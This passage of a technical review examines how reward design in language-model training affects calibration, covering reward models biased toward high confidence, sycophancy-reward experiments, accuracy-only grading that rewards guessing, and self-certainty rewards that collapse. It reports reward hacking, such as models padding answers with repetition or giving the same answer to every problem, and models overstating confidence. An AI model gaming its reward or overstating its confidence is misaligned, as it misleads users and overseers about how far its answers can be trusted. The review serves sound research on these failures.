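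The derivations also assume that p, the probability that the answer is correct, is fixed, but a language model can influence p by choosing what to answer. For this reason, Tan and colleagues classify the Brier and log scores as open to confidence reward hacking when used alone.

Finally, the guarantee requires that reported confidence affect the reward only through the scoring rule. If the reward is the negative Brier penalty plus a small bonus of 0.2 × q for sounding sure, the expected reward peaks at q = p + 0.1, so a model that is right 70% of the time scores best on average by reporting 80%. Raters who prefer a confident tone can introduce such a bonus even if no one specifies it.

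## Training that rewards only the answer or the rater's approval

Most reinforcement learning on language models does not score confidence, so any change in confidence is a side effect. The size of that side effect is the baseline for judging rewards that do score confidence.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that ordinary post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each of the options A to D with how often that option was right. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The plots count all four options, not just the one the model chose, which tends to make the error look smaller. For example, if a model overstates its chosen option by 0.1 and understates the other three by 0.1 in total, the average error per option is 0.05.

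The theory of proper scoring rules would predict the low starting figure, because pretraining minimizes the log loss on the next token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a model generated its likelier texts more or less often than they occur in the data, it could lower this loss just by rescaling their probabilities. Post-training replaces this loss with a reward that doesn't favor matching those frequencies.

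Developers intend some departure from the pretrained probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model that is calibrated in this sense must make errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. A model that says "I don't know" instead of sampling a date no longer matches its training text, but it is more useful. That benefit doesn't justify the change in GPT-4's plots, which concern multiple-choice options and not invented dates.

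Stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities after training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with human feedback, on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. The probabilities these models wrote down were typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the ECE. But both were measured after training, so the comparison doesn't show whether training harmed stated confidence. The ranking also depends on the model, since Gemma-3-4B's stated confidence was the worse calibrated of the two measures.

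### Reward models favor high confidence scores

Training on human feedback teaches a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, often using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that express certainty.

They used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each prompt, and a random score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with the high score higher, whether the response was the better or worse of its original pair. When the better response had the low score and the worse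 one had the high score, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than before. Every reward model they tested had this bias, though its strength varied, and it was weaker when the prompt didn't request a confidence score.

Preference data generally contain no numerical confidence, so raters can't have directly taught the reward models that 9 is better than 2. The bias may come from raters who liked confident wording. It may also arise because "Confidence: 9" looks like a good grade. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the reward model is scoring text unlike its training data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

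Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair, with a high and a low number on both responses. The loss is

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. This teaches the reward model to favor high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones.

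The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If m is 1, a response that scores 2 earns 2.8 at 90% confidence and 1.2 at 10%. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

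They started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama3-8B and trained it on 20,480 prompts. The table gives results for the confidence the model stated when it answered multiple-choice questions without showing its reasoning. "PPO with confidence requests" uses the uncorrected reward model but adds a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
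|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

For this model and style of answering, ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six question sets, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsens calibration. The damage is much clearer when the training prompts asked for confidence, so that the biased reward model could score it. ECE then rose on five of the six sets, and the results look like those of a model that writes "10" almost every time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained model got 10.46% right when it answered without showing its work. Its ECE was 0.8954, equal to the share it got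 wrong, and its AUROC was 0.50.

Both corrections lowered ECE but did little for discrimination. PPO-C cut ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.05 without raising AUROC above that of ordinary PPO, and on TruthfulQA its AUROC was no better than chance. This is partly because its reward is linear in s, so, as with absolute error, the model does best to report 1 for a response it expects to score above average and 0 for any other. The reward also equals m at s = 0, whatever the response scored, so the model can earn an average reward for a poor response by reporting zero confidence, which weakens its incentive to improve the response. When Leng and colleagues raised the multiplier from 0.5 to 2, ECE fell, but the model's scores also fell from 8.03 to 7.87 on MT-Bench and from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness.

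They also applied the PPO-M loss to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.62. More DPO training on the same pairs without the confidence numbers brought ECE down to 0.21, so some of the drop came from the extra data.

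### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

If raters' approval can inflate confidence, rewarding flattery should inflate it more. Sahoo tested this by training Qwen3-8B for 750 GRPO steps with a reward designed to produce sycophancy. The prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words expressing certainty. Sahoo trained a control model with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 correctly answered TriviaQA questions instead.

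Sahoo then measured token-probability confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions, using the probability of the option each model favored.

| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 0.556 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 0.549 |

The sycophantic model's ECE is 0.006 above the original's, and each interval is about 0.05 wide. The p-values are 0.38 against the original and 0.41 against the control, so differences this large would often arise by chance. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* found no collapse, and Sahoo describes the effect as directional but not significant.

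This result doesn't show that sycophantic rewards are harmless. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect. Also, the reward scored written agreement and certainty, whereas the test used the probabilities of the letters A to D, so stated confidence could have risen without changing the test result.

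Sahoo also fitted a correction to each model's option probabilities using 200 of the questions, then tested it on the other 800. The correction reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the corrected control. Sahoo interprets the remaining gap as a lasting effect of the sycophantic reward. But the original model's ECE after correction was 0.060, higher than both, so error that remains after correction is not a sign of sycophancy.

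### Rewarding only correct answers

Confidence rises even under correctness-only RL, which has no rater and where an automatic check of a mathematics answer can't favor confident wording. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning turned off, using GRPO on DeepScaleR. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model's mean token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

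They also report that overconfidence error, the version of ECE that counts only the overconfident groups, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their text gives these figures for AIME24, but their results table lists them as averages over five mathematics benchmarks. For AIME24 alone, the table has a rise from 0.431 to 0.505. The five-benchmark averages are:

| Confidence measured | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
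|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 0.490 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 0.604 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before GRPO | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 0.574 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Overconfidence error adds up some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, but for token probabilities after GRPO the table gives an overconfidence error of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. The rise in mean confidence doesn't fit the table either. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On AIME24 after training, accuracy was 0.425 and mean confidence was above 0.98, so ECE should be at least 0.555, but the table gives 0.370. Ma and colleagues may have combined token probabilities differently for the mean confidence and for the table.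 They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, which can hardly average 0.98 over whole solutions, because even at 0.999 per token, a 1,000-token solution would score 0.37.

The rise in overconfidence error for token probabilities is therefore weak evidence. The rise in mean confidence and the fall in AUROC are stronger evidence, because neither depends on how the two error columns relate. ECE fell, but accuracy also rose by 11 percentage points. If the model was overconfident in nearly every group, its mean stated confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or 0.90 before training and 0.95 after. In that case, ECE fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

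Meanwhile, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.53, making it nearly useless for picking out mistakes. Damani and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence after correctness-only RL looked like a constant 100%. The GRPO training prompts in Ma and colleagues' experiment did not include a request for a confidence number, so the reward can't have reinforced one directly. The change must have come through the weights, which the model uses for stating confidence as well as for everything else it does.

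### Why confidence rises without a reward for it

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of correctness-only RL. For a single question, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses:

expected reward = Σ (probability of y), summed over correct responses y

Unless training also rewards variety, every mixture of correct responses is optimal, as the proof in their appendix shows. If a question has two correct solutions, a model that gives each of them half the time earns a reward of 1, and so does a model that always gives the first. They state, incorrectly, that any optimal solution must put all the probability on one correct response. Their proof goes on to consider only solutions of that kind, although nothing in the reward favors them over the other mixtures.

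A model that collapses onto one correct response is still perfectly calibrated, because it is certain and right. It becomes overconfident only if that certainty spreads to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that it does, because a small change in a question changes the model's probabilities only slightly but can change which answer is correct. This is a plausible but separate claim about generalization.

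The path that training takes gives a better explanation for the loss of variety. Suppose a model gives correct response A with probability 0.4, correct response B with 0.1 and wrong response C with 0.5, so the average reward is 0.5. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, each response has its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability. One update changes each score in proportion to

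probability × (reward − average reward)

A's score rises by 0.2, B's rises by 0.05 and C's falls by 0.25, so the new probabilities are about 0.50, 0.11 and 0.40. A was 4 times as likely as B and is now about 4.6 times as likely, although both earn the same reward. The ratio keeps growing until the wrong response has a probability near zero and the updates become very small.

Random sampling adds to this. A group of eight samples has a 43% chance of containing no B, and an update from such a group can reinforce A but not B. Chance can also favor B, but a rare response is easier to lose than to recover.

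Neither effect is inevitable. Some update rules change the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, which would keep the ratio at 4. A penalty for departing from the initial model also favors the original ratio, but Ma and colleagues set that penalty to zero. Real models share weights across all responses and questions, so this example covers only part of the process. In the example, though, the effects come from the training algorithm and its settings, which developers can change without changing what they reward.

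### Accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Like correctness-only RL, most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, because a guess with any chance p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

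p > L ÷ (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question and call this an open rubric. Developers could also include such a penalty in the training reward.

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower only because it declined more often.

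OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores still shape models, because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. This seems likely, but their evidence for it is indirect. GPT-5-mini is something of a counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy on this test. The influence is more direct in correctness-only RL, because the reward itself trains the model, and it gives a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" the same zero.

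Another response is to add more tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that this would be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They examined ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's scale may give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6. The researchers also don't expect better models to eliminate the problem, because a model has no way to find the answers to some questions, such as a person's unlisted birthday.

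It's harder to say what the penalty should be. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. This suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. But a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could do far more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Stating the penalty makes the grading fair, but real users seldom state one. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess otherwise, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use.

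Their argument also doesn't explain why a model would overstate its confidence. Accuracy-only grading gives "1847, but I'm only 20% sure" the same mark as "1847", so it rewards guessing but not false confidence. A model could guess at every question, state perfectly calibrated probabilities, and still get full marks for its right answers. Something else must push the stated confidence up, such as a biased reward model or the side effects of correctness-only RL.

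### Frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, all reported accuracies were below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 0.70. Models with errors this large stated high confidence on most of the questions they got wrong. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always states 95% confidence would have an error of 0.75. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these figures probably overstate the problem in everyday use.

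In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four frontier models on SimpleQA. They measured confidence by whether a model chose to answer, rather than by asking it for a probability. The first three columns of the table give results when the prompt didn't mention penalties; the shares of wrong answers and refusals are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns give the share right minus the share wrong, first without and then with a description in the prompt of a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

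| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Without a stated rule, three of the four models answered almost everything. All four had better net scores when the rule was stated, so they could identify doubtful answers to some extent. But with rules equivalent to higher penalties, of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

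The models had information about their own uncertainty that they didn't use by default. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, with no rule stated, this cut the share of wrong answers from 0.28 to 0.09 but also cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. The other three models also made fewer errors and lost accuracy, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy alone would reject it for all four. With a stated penalty, the same method raised every model's score.

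Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalize cost, so the table is a poor guide to which company's model is best calibrated. All four companies have since released newer models. SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts, and a model that is overconfident when recalling dates may be calibrated quite differently on mathematics or code.

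## Training that rewards the model for being confident

Correctness-only RL raises confidence as a side effect. Some developers instead use the model's own certainty as the reward, which lets them train on questions that have no answer key. This reward depends on no independent evidence, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration as it depends less on such evidence.

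### Five rewards for certainty

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares five rewards of this kind. In the table, T is the number of tokens in a response, pₜ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, and yₜ is the token the model wrote there.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Low token entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σ p log p over all candidate tokens |
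| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Response probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(uniform distribution, pₜ) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the most common answer among N samples, otherwise 0 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a model splits its probability evenly between two candidates for the next token, the entropy is 0.69. A 90/10 split gives 0.33, and putting all the probability on one token gives 0. Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

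The first four rewards use token probabilities, and majority vote uses consistency across outputs. None uses stated confidence, so the results below are weak evidence of how sure these models would say they are if asked.

### Why accuracy can rise without an answer key

All five rewards make a model's favored responses more likely. He and colleagues work this out for majority vote. Suppose the majority answer has probability p, and training includes a penalty of weight β for moving away from the current model. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty gives that answer the probability

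p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.80, and repeating the step gives 0.92 and then 0.97. He and colleagues conclude that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer stays the same and becomes more likely with every update. Strictly, the second condition is too weak, since a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 paper on a related reward, also concludes that the most likely answer comes to dominate, whether or not it is right.

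If the penalty is measured against the original model instead of the current one, the probability in this example stops at 0.80. In practice the penalty is usually too small to matter. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a weight of 0.001, which makes the limit in this formula indistinguishable from 1.

Rewarding confidence pushes the model toward the answer it already favors, which helps when that answer is usually right. A model that solves a problem in 60% of attempts, and scatters the other 40% over various mistakes, can learn to solve it every time without anyone telling it the answer.

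Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report gains of this kind from the token-entropy reward in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train six models: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and four versions of Qwen2.5, all tuned to follow instructions. For comparison, they also trained with rewards only for answers in the correct format, and with random rewards. The table gives accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

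| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.423 | 0.110 | 0.311 | 0.502 |
| Correct format | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.458 | 0.156 | 0.338 | 0.528 |
| Random | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.459 | 0.156 | 0.342 | 0.528 |
| Self-certainty | 0.929 | 0.783 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.337 | 0.555 |
| Majority vote | 0.933 | 0.822 | 0.521 | 0.172 | 0.346 | 0.559 |
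| Low token entropy | 0.911 | 0.823 | 0.518 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.577 |

Across the six models and five benchmarks, the entropy reward improved accuracy in all 30 cases and beat the format reward in 25. But for the model in the table, a random reward produced about a third of the average gain. The entropy reward's lead over majority vote comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

Most of these results also come from the questions used in training, although the model never saw the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training and test questions. There, the entropy reward scored 0.099 higher than the format reward on Mistral-7B, but no more than 0.010 higher on any other model, and it scored lower on three of the six models.

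Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail catastrophically if the model is confidently wrong. They nevertheless describe their models as well calibrated overall because confidence and accuracy rose together during training, but confidence can rise with accuracy and still end up far above it.

### Seventy right answers out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times each, and its confidence in its most common answer is the share of samples that give that answer. On 50 questions the share is 90%, and the answer is right on 45. On the other 50 the share is 50%, and the answer is right on 25. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated. Training on agreement then pushes every share toward 100% without changing which answer is most common, so accuracy stays at 70%.

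| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence in the most common answer | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of a single sampled answer | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The range for a single answer depends on how often the right answer appears among the less common ones. Single answers clearly improve, but the model's repeated samples now agree as fully on its 30 wrong answers as on its 70 right ones. Changing every confidence score from 1 to 0.7 would repair ECE but not AUROC.

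Discrimination may survive for a while. Training can raise the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 on one question and from 0.5 to 0.99 on another without changing their order, although 16 sampled answers to either question would usually all agree.

Calibration can also improve before it gets worse. If a model's answers agree 60% of the time and its most common answer is right 70% of the time, more agreement at first brings confidence closer to accuracy. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall because accuracy rises. This applies here too, since a model that is fully confident in every answer still lowers its ECE by getting more answers right.

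Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on DeepScaleR mathematics problems, using the same problems at every step. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority answer, and the other rewarded answers that matched the answer key. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised single-answer accuracy on the held-out MATH-500 problems by 0.237, nearly as much as training with the answer key (0.262). But it had raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples only from 0.747 to 0.772, compared with 0.845 with the answer key.

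The average majority-vote reward is the share of samples that agree with the majority. On the training problems, the gap between this reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, which suggests increasing overconfidence. With the answer key, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Even the calibrated model in the example above has a gap of between 0.04 and 0.17, because a single answer is less accurate than the most common one. The gap is therefore not itself a calibration error.

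Wilson and colleagues also give the best reason to expect more from this training than the example allows. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, and 13 of those answers were right afterwards. The model never trained on these problems, so it must have improved by training on others.

Their explanation is that wrong votes push the model's weights in unrelated directions, which mostly cancel in a batch of 256 problems, while right votes share a direction and add up. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they flipped about 20% of the correct rewards at random, and the expected update still pointed the same way as the update from the answer key. When they flipped the same share according to response length, the cosine between the two updates fell to 0.29. Majority vote can therefore work well despite many wrong votes, provided the mistakes have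 little in common. Rewards for token-level certainty are riskier in this respect, because they favor the same kind of response on every problem.

### Five rewards and three patterns of failure

Accuracy usually falls with longer training. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of the five rewards on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 math problems. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and tested the models on AIME and AMC problems. The rewards failed in three ways.

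**Very short answers.** Every extra token lowers the response probability, so the model learned to write overly brief answers.

The token-entropy and log-probability rewards are averages over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable text. The model did this by padding its responses with repetition. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.3, adding 100 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.01 lowers the overall average to about 0.16, which raises the reward.

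Self-certainty and majority vote lasted longest as rewards. Accuracy declined slowly under both but did not collapse during one pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that models can't use length or repetition to raise the majority-vote reward because it depends only on final answers.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of samples per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as the proxy score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

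Other groups have described how collapsed models behave. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority vote on DAPO. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Later, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another case, in which Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions. In one response the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another it derived the correct maximum speed of a wheel, but it gave "0" as the final answer to both. All its samples agreed, so both responses earned the full reward.

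Open-ended writing has no final answer to vote on, so developers have to reward the probability of the text itself. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded tokens according to their log-probability under a fixed, fine-tuned model. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the model being trained, so the optimal policy is to always choose the token that is most probable under the fixed model. The writing became more predictable and less varied. Even so, language models acting as judges scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct higher on eight of nine writing measures with this reward than with fine-tuning alone.

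#### What predicts collapse

He et al. argue that the main factor is how well confidence matches correctness before training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, using the log-probability reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

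Models also differed greatly in how long they could train before failing. With majority vote on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from examples of reasoning, over 80% of self-assigned rewards matched the answer key throughout training.

This led He and colleagues to propose the "model collapse step", the point in training at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards match the answer key. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary RL that rewards only correctness. Finding the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that RL training in full. They say the method needs no answer key, but their definition of the collapse step requires one.

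Training on more problems can also make collapse more likely. Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suspect that a model can memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior, but that thousands of problems require changes that affect everything it does.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

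*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a different explanation, using a mathematical model simple enough to solve. The model has N questions, each with two possible answers. Each question has its own adjustable parameter, and one shared parameter pushes all questions toward the same answer. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

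If p is the probability of one answer, majority voting among three samples pushes its log-odds, on average, by

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each question moves toward the answer it already favors. Apart from the learning rate, the log-odds of a question change at each step by

F ÷ N + λ² × (average of F over all questions)

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter. Each question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameter gets all of it.

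If half the questions favor each answer, the average of F is zero and the shared parameter stays put. Random sampling soon upsets this balance slightly. While the questions are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small shared push makes the imbalance larger, which strengthens the push. Once the questions are surer than that, they resist it. More questions mean slower progress on each one, which leaves more time for the shared push to grow. Collapse becomes likely when the number of questions exceeds roughly

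2.6 ÷ (λ² × ln(0.096 ÷ F))

where F takes its value at the initial confidence. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, this gives about 510 questions, and Ding's simulations put the threshold at 536. The threshold rises from 189 questions at an initial confidence of 54% to 8,740 at 75%. Above 79%, the simulated models never collapsed.

In these simulations, the initial majority answer was right on 80% of the questions. In runs that collapsed, the self-assessed reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, because every question ended up with the same answer. That implies a calibration error of about 0.5. Runs below the threshold avoided collapse and kept accuracy near 0.80, but confidence still moved toward 1, which implies an error approaching 0.2.

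Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the evidence for them is indirect. The theory reproduces He and colleagues' finding that small datasets are safer. The science model that answered "0" to everything also looks like an extreme case of a shared push. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared push prevented collapse in every run, and restoring it brought collapse back.

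The numerical predictions did worse. Those based on the network before training were right 71% of the time about whether collapse was more likely than not, no better than always predicting collapse. One network predicted to be safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, so a developer can't rely on the formula to choose a safe number of problems.

Wilson and colleagues' measurements may help reconcile this with the early success of majority vote. The errors that majority vote introduced at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the updates from the answer key. The errors were therefore slightly aligned. This alignment did little harm in 20 steps, but a feedback loop like Ding's could amplify it over hundreds.

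### Early stopping, small datasets and diversity bonuses

These rewards can reasonably be defended as a way to raise accuracy, because training can stop before collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy peaks on a small set of questions with known answers. Their peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. It matched training with an answer key on two of three datasets and reached 75% of that method's final accuracy on DAPO.

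Early stopping does less for calibration than for accuracy, because the two can peak at different points in training. In the 70-of-100 example, single-answer accuracy is highest when every confidence has reached 1, but the Brier score of the most common answer is best before training starts. A developer could track both on a labelled validation set, but that brings back the need for an answer key, if only a small one.

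Training on a small dataset preserves general ability better than it preserves calibration on the training questions. He et al. tested an extreme case with 32 problems, where the majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. Accuracy on other benchmarks improved, but after 100 steps none of the majority answers on the training problems was right, while agreement among the samples kept increasing. When accuracy is zero, calibration error equals confidence, so it grows with agreement.

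This matters for the use they recommend as safe, which is to train a model briefly on the same questions it has to answer. When they did this with 40 AMC problems, accuracy improved and the model did not collapse. But once training has rewarded agreement among samples on those questions, that agreement is a poor guide to whether the answers are correct.

A third option is to also reward rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large such a bonus must be. If seven of eight samples agree, majority vote gives those seven a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. The bonus adds −c × ln(share of samples with that answer) to each sample's reward, which favors the lone answer by c × ln 7. This outweighs the majority reward if c is greater than 1 ÷ ln 7, or about 0.514.

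The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. In six runs without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the tracked problems ended with at least 95% of samples giving the same answer. With c = 0.6, at most 2% did.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | not given |
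| Majority vote | 0.481 | 0.561 |
| Majority vote with bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but removed nearly all the improvement on a single attempt. A separate model that picked the best of 32 answers scored 0.569 with the bonus and 0.526 without it. It scored 0.603 with the untrained model's answers, so this training made results worse for anyone with a good way to choose among answers.

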